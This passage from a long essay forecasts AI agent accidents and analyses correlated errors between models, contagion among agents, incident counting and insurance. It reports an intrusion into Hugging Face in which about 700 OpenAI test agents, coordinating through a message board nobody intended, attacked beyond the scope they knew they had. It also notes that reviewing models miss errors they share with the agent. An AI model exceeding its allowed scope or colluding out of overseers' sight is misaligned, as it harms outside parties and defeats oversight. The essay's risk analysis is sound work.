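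If the three providers had equal shares of 80% of the 1 trillion actions agents take in a year, each would handle about 5 billion actions a week. Suppose a bad update at one provider raises the hazard per action from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 for a week (both invented figures). The update would cause about 51,000 extra incidents, half as many as all agents normally cause in a year. If this happened once a decade, it would raise the long-run average by only 5%, so a forecast of the average could omit it and still look accurate.

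According to Trout and colleagues, providers limit such failures by offering several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers do so by keeping a backup with another provider. Backups are most useful when a model stops responding. If a model responds normally but deletes the wrong records, nothing triggers a switch to the backup. Trout and colleagues add that rapid patching and replacement shorten the time a hidden flaw can remain in use.

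Agents also depend on the same tools and services. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use, according to Trout and colleagues, and a misconfiguration at one could affect many agents at once. Shared tools can raise the pass-through rate, b, for every agent that uses them. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's API deleted volumes immediately for all customers, so agents at unrelated companies lacked the same safeguard.

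Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same models, cloud companies or tools. They also estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge from interactions between agents. A forecaster can list the shared dependencies but has little data on how often those dependencies fail.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies should help if their mistakes are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, which has more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

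Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while a one standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. If this pattern continues, models from rival companies will make more similar mistakes as they improve.

More recent studies point the same way:

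- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.
- In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulates financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether the same holds in other fields.
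- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This overstates how alike the models are, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

Copies of one model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that use the same model. The standard formula for the number of independent agents that a correlated group is worth is:

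effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten agents with ρ = 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only about 1.5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

These correlations can't be applied directly to agents at work, because all these tests give every model the same questions, whereas most agents work on different tasks. Two copies of a model may share a weakness but not meet the situation that exposes it on the same day. Their failures would coincide if something put many agents in that situation at once, such as a change to a popular tool that made an old command delete more than it used to. The correlations are better evidence of how many agents would fail in such a case than of how often such cases arise.

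The results matter more directly for safeguards, because a reviewing model evaluates the same action that the agent proposed. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The overrating was greater when the models came from the same company. A classifier that reviews an agent's commands could likewise miss the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. Its pass-through rate should therefore be measured on the agent's own mistakes rather than on dangerous commands written by testers.

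Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. An operator who relies on several models to catch a bad command could overestimate the protection in the same way by assuming that the models fail independently.

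### Shared shocks and chain reactions

Nagaraj and Lee work out mathematically what happens to a large group of agents under three kinds of dependence. They chose illustrative parameters and did not calibrate them to any real deployment, so the results show how each mechanism works but not how likely it is.

In the model, each agent does 0.15 units of harm on average through its own mistakes, and there is a 3% chance of a shared shock, such as a bad model update, that adds 1 unit of harm for every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. The measure of a bad outcome is the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. With many agents, individual mistakes even out, but three in every five of those worst cases include the shock, so the average is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. That is more than four times the expected harm, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. Without the shock, it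 would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

The floor falls if fewer agents are exposed to the shock. If only half received the faulty update, the floor would be 0.45. Releasing an update to a small share of agents first helps, as long as someone notices the fault before the rest receive it. Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that reviewing actions afterwards can't lower the floor for irreversible harm, because they assume review comes too late to stop such actions. That assumption would not hold for a check that runs before the action takes effect.

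**A contagion threshold.** One agent's failure can also spread to others, for example through a shared password or a corrupted file. The outcome depends on the branching ratio, the average number of other agents to which an affected agent passes the problem. An agent connected to 20 others, with a 10% chance of affecting each, has a branching ratio of 2. Below 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a large share of the group, S, which is the solution of:

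S = 1 − exp(−branching ratio × S)

| Branching ratio | Share of agents that a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Close to 0 |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. With a ratio of 2 and 16 equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5% of all agents. But the groups have to be isolated from every route by which failures can spread. In one example, technical connections alone give a safe ratio of 0.8, but agents also act on one another's messages, which raises it to 1.2. An accidental outbreak of this kind might start when an agent writes in a shared document that a live database is a test copy. Other agents could act on that note without any fault in their own software.

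**Self-exciting events.** The third model follows incidents over time. If each incident triggers n others on average, and each of those triggers n more, the expected total from one original incident is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

The total is 2 if n is 0.5, 10 if n is 0.9, and 20 if n is 0.95. If n is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and incidents would continue until someone intervened or the agents had nothing left to damage. Small errors in n matter a great deal when n is near 1, since raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total.

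When one agent's incident can trigger others, the expected count itself can be wrong. A rate measured by testing agents one at a time includes only the original incidents, so a forecaster has to multiply it by 1/(1 − n), where n is the average number of incidents that each incident directly triggers. A rate taken from the logs of agents working together already includes the triggered incidents, so multiplying it would count them twice.

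Agents' failures could become correlated even if the agents share no model. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that copy one another more when conditions are bad. In their example, each agent adds 10% of its peers' average harm to its own in normal conditions and 60% in bad ones, which occur 3% of the time. Average harm is then 0.29 in the worst 5% of cases, compared with 0.17 over all cases, although every agent's own mistakes are independent. They call the rise in copying a conjecture, and nobody has tested it yet. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people, so agents may copy less than people do.

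A shared shock and a chain reaction both produce a burst of incidents, so aggregate counts can't distinguish them. The difference matters for prevention because staged releases limit the damage from a bad update, while isolating agents from one another limits a chain reaction. To tell them apart, an operator would need to record each agent's model version, its tools and the messages it received before it failed.

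### One incident or 700

The largest known case of agents acting together was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It became public in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that an agent had created, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Bouke quotes the independent investigation as finding that the agents knew the attack was out of scope. It was therefore far from an ordinary mistake, but it is still a useful test of how to count linked failures.

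The agents' behavior had common causes. They were taking the same test, which included tasks no model had ever solved, and they could read one another's findings. Participation in the message board rose with the models' reasoning effort, from about zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest, according to Bouke's reading of a chart in OpenAI's report. Seven of the 22 incidents in his audit involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel nobody had intended to provide. So giving agents separate tasks doesn't guarantee that they will act independently.

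In the contagion model, an outbreak that reached 700 of 1,200 agents would correspond to a branching ratio of about 1.5. The model assumes random connections, but these agents had a hierarchy in which some assigned work to others, so the figure only illustrates how far above the threshold a group might be.

The intrusion counts as one incident because its actions were linked, but a forecaster could also count the 700 agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has run 50 such tests with 30,000 agents each, that only this one went wrong, and that the developer plans ten more.

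| | Counted as one incident | Counted as 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 1 in 50 tests | 1 in 2,143 agents |
| Expected in the next ten tests | 0.2 incidents | 140 agents taking part |
| Chance of at least one, if the units are independent | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 95% range for the rate, if the units are independent | 40 times lower to 5.6 times higher | 7% lower to 7% higher |

The expected counts agree because 0.2 expected incidents times 700 agents per incident is 140. The other rows disagree because the 700 agents were not independent. Counting them separately turns an 18% chance of at least one incident into near certainty and makes a rate based on one event look precise.

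The denominator also has to include the agents from tests in which nothing happened. If the developer divided 700 by only the 30,000 agents in the failed test, it would get 2.3% and expect 7,000 agents to take part in failures during the next ten tests, 50 times too many. This mistake is easy to make after a famous incident because investigators publish figures for the run that went wrong and rarely for the uneventful ones.

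Frequency and severity must use the same unit. If the intrusion had cost $7 million in total, a forecaster could count it as one serious incident or as 700 incidents of $10,000 each, none of them serious. Multiplying 700 incidents by the full $7 million would overstate the loss 700-fold. The choice of unit also matters when one failure affects many victims. The CrowdStrike outage cost the Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, an average of about $11 million each. It is one catastrophic incident if a forecaster groups losses by cause, but possibly none if the forecaster counts each company separately.

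For agents, it is better to group incidents by cause and report the expected number of groups and their sizes. Multiplying the number of groups by their average size gives the total count. The sizes are harder to estimate than the number because a few large groups can contain most of the incidents, just as a few large losses can make up most of the cost.

Insurers also have to settle in their contracts whether losses with a shared cause count as one incident or several. If one bad update causes 100 losses of $1 million each, an insurer that covers up to $10 million per incident owes $10 million if the losses count as one incident and $100 million if they count separately. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify which shared factors make several losses count as one. For now, insurers limit their exposure mainly by excluding large-scale outages at model providers and keeping policy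 limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

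## A complete forecast worked through and checked

Multiplying the factors from the earlier sections gives about 200 serious incidents in 2027 and nearly 600 in 2030. Compared with the public record, these totals appear several times too high, so the forecast needs correcting. All the results in this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured the factors for the same set of agents and the value of q is largely a judgement.

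### The multiplication

Agents take about 1 trillion actions a year at 2026 rates. In the central projection, that number grows 2.3-fold each year, to 2.3 trillion in 2027 and 30 trillion in 2030.

The two measurements of coding agents in real use put *a* between 1 in 5,200 and 1 in 9 million. The geometric mean of those two rates is about 1 in 200,000. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks gives a similar rate of serious flags for GPT-6 Astra, about 1 in 160,000 actions if each task took 100. The forecast assumes that *a* falls by 40% a year and is the same for other kinds of work as for coding.

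In Anthropic's experiment, b was 11% when a classifier reviewed commands and 86% when people did. The middle of this range is about 30%.

The forecast splits q into two parts. The first is the share of incidents that cost more than $10,000, for which 1 in 100 is a guess. The second is the distribution of losses above that amount, which is assumed to be a Pareto curve with a tail exponent of 1, within the range of 0.7 to 1.2 found for banks' operational losses. On that curve, 1 in 100 losses above $10,000 exceeds $1 million, and 1 in 1,000 losses above $1 million exceeds $1 billion. The forecast covers only financial losses because there is no basis yet for a rate of deaths or injuries.

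| Step | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (N) | 2.3 trillion | 30 trillion |
| × attempt rate (a) | 3 per million | 0.65 per million |
| = destructive attempts | 6.9 million | 19.5 million |
| × pass-through rate (b) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| = incidents | 2.07 million | 5.85 million |
| × share costing over $10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| = incidents over $10,000 | 20,700 | 58,500 |
| × share of those over $1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
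| = serious incidents | 207 | 585 |
| × share of those over $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| = catastrophic incidents | 0.21 | 0.59 |

*Illustration only.*

### How the uncertainty combines

If four factors are each uncertain by ten times in either direction, their product could be off by 10,000 times, but only if all four errors were as large as possible and in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their uncertainties, measured in powers of ten, combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Each factor has an uncertainty of 1, so the product has an uncertainty of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, or about 100 times in either direction.

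The ranges in this forecast are less even. For 2027, N is uncertain by a factor of about 10, a by about 40, b by about 3, the share of incidents over $10,000 by 10, and the tail exponent's effect on serious incidents by 4. The same rule gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 190 in either direction, so the forecast of 207 serious incidents ranges from about 1 to about 39,000.

That calculation treats the errors as independent, but some may be linked, which would widen the range. For example, if a was estimated from monitors that mostly flag harmless behaviour, then a is too high, and q is too high as well because the few flagged actions that take effect do less damage than assumed.

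### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input, 2027 | Range tried | Serious incidents | Catastrophic incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate (a) | 1 in 15 million to 1 in 8,700 | 5 to 8,000 | 0.005 to 8 |
| Actions (N) | 0.23 to 23 trillion | 21 to 2,070 | 0.02 to 2.1 |
| Share costing over $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 21 to 2,070 | 0.02 to 2.1 |
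| Tail exponent | 1.3 to 0.7 | 52 to 820 | 0.007 to 6.5 |
| Pass-through rate (b) | 11% to 86% | 76 to 590 | 0.08 to 0.6 |

The attempt rate has the largest effect on both forecasts. The tail exponent ranks fourth for serious incidents but a close second for catastrophic ones, where it changes the result a thousandfold. The pass-through rate has the smallest effect on both because it cannot exceed 100% and published tests have narrowed its range.

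Measuring a more accurately would therefore help most. Williams and colleagues report that their replay forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. Knowing a to within a factor of five would shrink the uncertainty in the number of serious incidents from a factor of 190 to about 56. Knowing b exactly would reduce it only to about 170.

The 2030 forecast of 585 serious incidents assumes that the hazard falls by 40% a year. The forecast rises to about 3,000 if the hazard falls by only 10% a year, and drops to about 120 if it falls by 60%. Varying N between 5 and 100 trillion gives between 98 and 1,950 incidents. The 2030 figures also assume that no disaster happens first. Trout and colleagues suggest that a large accident could set back adoption by a decade, as Three Mile Island and Fukushima did for nuclear power, and N would then be much smaller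 than projected.

### Checking the method against the past year

Agents were taking actions at a rate of 1 trillion a year by the second half of 2026, but use was growing quickly, so the total over the past year was lower. If use grew about as fast as traffic through Google's API, the total was about half a trillion. Applying the central rates for 2026 to that total gives the following forecast.

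| | Predicted for the past year | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of any size | 750,000 | 34 agent failures that did harm, from 2022 to September 2026 (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Serious incidents | 75 | 1 possible case, Amazon's $1.8 million overspend |
| Catastrophic incidents | 0.075 | 0 |

The first row is a weak test of the forecast, since almost nobody reports an overwritten file. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates, partly because it records so few of the cases in which a control worked. The third row fits the forecast, but a forecast ten times lower would fit equally well. The second row is the useful comparison, since the method predicts 75 incidents and at most one is publicly known.

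**Under-reporting.** The forecast could still be right if companies hide most of their losses. One known case is compatible with an average of up to about 4.7 public cases a year, so if there were really 75 cases a year, no more than 1 in 16 could have become public. That is possible for losses of a few million dollars, which a large company can absorb without telling anyone. Small incidents are certainly more common than the registers suggest. *65% of Orgs Reported AI Agent-related Incidents Last Year* (Greenberg) takes its headline figure from a Cloud Security Alliance survey, which was commissioned by a security vendor, Token Security, and covers security incidents as well as accidents. Under-reporting is a much less plausible explanation for catastrophic losses, because a company could hardly conceal the loss of $1 billion.

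**Inflated attempt rates.** Both measurements behind the range for *a* also count non-destructive actions. If only one flagged action in ten would have damaged anything, the prediction falls from 75 to 7.5.

**A misjudged pass-through rate.** People may be more careful with their own systems than Anthropic's paid testers were, which would make the 86% too high. Of the registry's 38 accidents involving generative agents that acted, 33 involved agents working with considerable or full autonomy, and only one involved an agent that needed approval for consequential steps. Approval may therefore stop more accidents than the experiment suggests, although people may also be reluctant to report an accident they approved. A lower b cannot explain the whole gap, because reducing it from 30% to 11% still leaves 28 serious incidents.

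**Losses may be smaller than assumed.** In software work, people can often reverse most of the damage. If that means only 1 incident in 1,000 costs more than $10,000, instead of 1 in 100, the prediction is again 7.5.

Company records could show which explanation is right. At the central rates, a company whose agents take 200 million actions a year should have about 300 incidents, three of them costing more than $10,000. Ten such companies would have about 30 incidents above $10,000. If their records show roughly that many, the gap in the public record is mostly due to companies not disclosing incidents. If they show three or four, at least one of the inputs is too high. An insurer or a regulator could run this check without publishing any company's name.

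### A forecast corrected for the record

Until someone runs that check, a forecaster has to guess what share of serious incidents become public. One in ten is a reasonable guess, and it implies about 10 serious incidents over the past year. The plausible range for that count is 1 to 100. The low end would mean that Amazon's overspend was the only serious incident anywhere, and the high end would mean that no more than about 1 in 20 became public.

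The next table starts from 10 and applies the same tail exponent, growth in use and fall in the hazard as before. The ranges combine uncertainty in the starting figure and the tail. For 2030, they also include uncertainty in growth and improvement.

| | Past year | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 10 (1 to 100) | 28 (3 to 280) | 78 (3 to 1,700) |
| Catastrophic incidents | 0.01 | 0.03 (0.001 to 0.6) | 0.08 (0.002 to 3) |
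| Chance of at least one catastrophic incident | | About 7% | About 19% |

*Illustration only.*

The chances in the last row are higher than the central counts alone would give because they average over the whole range. For example, the central count would give 3% instead of 7%. Most of the 7% comes from the minority of cases in which agents are much more dangerous, or the tail much heavier, than the central estimate assumes. The chances also assume that incidents are independent. Clustering of the kind described in "When many agents fail together" would lower the chances without changing the expected counts.

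This version is better because the record rules out the upper part of the first forecast's range. But it starts from a single case, and whether that case was an accident is debatable. One undisputed $50 million accident would be a reason to raise the estimates, particularly of the tail.

### Extending the trend in reported incidents

A forecaster can also extrapolate the count of reported incidents without estimating the separate factors. One published forecast does this by fitting a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database. The regression treats each year's count as a random draw around a smooth curve, which can bend in 2021, when the number of incidents began to rise faster. A second model divides each year's total among seven kinds of risk. The forecast's median for 2030 is 1,902 incidents, with a 90% range of about 1,250 to 2,500.

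The forecast describes this as 6 to 11 times the 215 incidents of 2025, but its table gives 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the estimate for 2025. With 302 as the baseline, the multiple is about 4 to 8.

The model did fairly well when it predicted one year ahead from earlier data. It forecast 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, against actual totals of 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple extension of recent growth. But all three forecasts were too low, and nobody can yet check a forecast five years ahead. The forecasters also set the width of the range using the same three years they tested it on.

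Most of the forecast total is unrelated to agent accidents. Deliberate misuse and misinformation account for 1,110 of the 2030 incidents. The category closest to agent accidents, failures and limitations of AI systems, rises from 59 in 2026 to 206 in 2030, a factor of 3.5. The factor-based forecast gives 3.9 over the same four years, at the same yearly rate of use. The similarity is reassuring but could be luck, because the first figure is for reported incidents and the second is for what agents do. If journalists lose interest in AI failures, the number of reported incidents will fall even if agents cause just as many accidents.

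Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports a similar trend, citing the insurance broker WTW's research network, which found that AI incidents rose about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Totals in the AI Incident Database grew 48% a year over the same period, so both figures may be based on many of the same public reports.

A trend forecast needs no estimate of a, b or q, and anyone can check it at the end of each year. But it doesn't account for the size of losses, so it can't estimate serious incidents. It also doesn't show what would happen if companies changed their agents' permissions.

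### Converting a benchmark score into a cost

Yu and colleagues use a benchmark to estimate a company's yearly cost from copyright claims. Their example uses GPT-4 Turbo, an older chatbot model, on a medium-sized platform.

| Step | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| × share of queries that try to get round the model's rules | 1% | 36,000 |
| × benchmark failure rate on copyright | 0.6% | 216 failures |
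| × share of failures that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% | 0.43 claims |
| × average damages | $31,591 | About $13,600 |

They round the result to $10,000 a year and call it an order-of-magnitude illustration. The cost would be a hundred to a thousand times higher with damages near the top of the usual range, about $2.9 million per claim, or on a platform with a million daily users.

The structure is the same as N × a × b × q. The second and third steps together give an attempt rate, and the fourth corresponds to b. A company that left out the 1% would overstate its costs a hundredfold. Even 1% is too high here, because it covers attempts to break the rules for any reason, and few of those concern copyright.

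Because the last step uses an average loss, the method gives only an expected cost. That may be enough for copyright claims, but a forecaster of agent accidents also needs the probability of very large losses.

Yu and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin, like engineers who design bridges to carry more than the expected load. They treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on real-world risk, because tests miss some kinds of failure. For agents, a margin makes sense only after correcting for tests that tempt the agent in every scenario.

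Insurers may prefer to work from particular customers' logs. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose underwriting agents from traces, which are records of what the agents did. This avoids extrapolating from benchmarks to real use, but estimating how often rare losses occur would take a great many traces.

### What forecasters and insiders expect

Prediction markets are of little help. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they cover only a small sample of questions of general interest and that people game the criteria for settling them. A question on agent accidents would be especially easy to dispute because it would have to define an agent, an accident and the cost.

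AI systems trained to make forecasts could answer far more questions. According to Alexander, they now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers don't yet know how far this skill carries over to other kinds. Questions about accidents that have never happened are an obvious test, because forecasters get little feedback on them.

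*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from a loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. This estimate is of little use to an accident forecaster, because such a disaster is millions of times deadlier than the threshold for a catastrophic incident and need not be an accident. The questions about smaller disasters are more relevant. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses, which may be informative about larger ones.

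Many AI industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within 6 to 12 months, according to an Axios report cited in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. This doesn't contradict a 7% chance for 2027, because they mostly have a cyberattack in mind, which the accident forecast excludes. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

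Trout and colleagues describe a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes this as a scenario, not a forecast. It reports that some in the industry think such warnings are overstated and note that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind the report, would profit from more demand for specialist cover. In the corrected forecast for 2027, the chance of an accident that large is about 1 in 3,600 with a tail exponent of 1, and about 1 in 110 with an exponent of 0.7. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the calculation extends the curve to losses nearly 20 times larger than those from the CrowdStrike outage.

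### Failures that nobody has modelled

The most serious objection to all these forecasts is that the worst accidents will come from failures that nobody has data on. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, gives an example. Companies may soon let agents respond first when systems break down, and the agents will fix most problems. One day a breakdown will be too complex for them, and instead of calling a person, they will try one repair after another and make things worse. The people who eventually step in will have to work out what the original fault was, what the agents changed, and how to stop agents that are still trying repairs.

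The formula handles this badly because each repair may be within the agent's authority, so nobody would count it as a destructive attempt. Permission limits wouldn't stop it either, because an agent needs broad permissions to repair anything. The loss is likely to be large, since the agents act only when something important has already failed. A comment on the post compares this to Knight Capital, where attempts to fix the faulty trading system increased the damage.

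A single route to catastrophe missing from the forecast could add more expected incidents than all the routes it includes. If agents' failed repairs had a 1 in 20 chance (an invented figure) of causing a billion-dollar loss in 2027, they would add 0.05 expected catastrophic incidents, compared with 0.03 from all other causes in the corrected forecast. Current tests are unlikely to reveal such routes. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known failures with known triggers, and only 2 test for unanticipated failures.

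Defenders of these estimates reply that they are for comparing safeguards and setting targets, not for predicting an exact number of accidents. Bouke notes that halving a and halving b reduce the hazard equally. This holds whether the true hazard is one in a million or one in a billion, so a company can compare two safeguards without knowing how many accidents to expect. The US federal government already asks for numbers of this kind. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that it has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks.

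The reply is right about targets but only partly right about comparisons. Suppose that half of a company's expected losses come from failures it has modelled and half from failures it has not. A better classifier that prevents 60% of the modelled losses but none of the others would cut the total by 30%. A daily cap on what an agent can spend or delete might prevent 40% of both kinds, cutting the total by 40%. A forecast of only the modelled half would wrongly rank the classifier first. Companies should therefore give extra weight to safeguards that limit damage whatever the cause, such as caps, backups and staged releases.

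Monitoring targets work better because they turn a goal that nobody can observe into one that a company can check every week. The company with 200 million actions a year might accept one serious incident per decade. If 1 incident in 10,000 is serious, that allows 1,000 incidents of all sizes a year, or about 19 a week. The company would learn within weeks if incidents were running at twice that rate, whereas counting serious incidents could take decades. The target assumes that 1 incident in 10,000 is serious, so the company would have to lower the target whenever agents gained access to larger accounts or more important systems.
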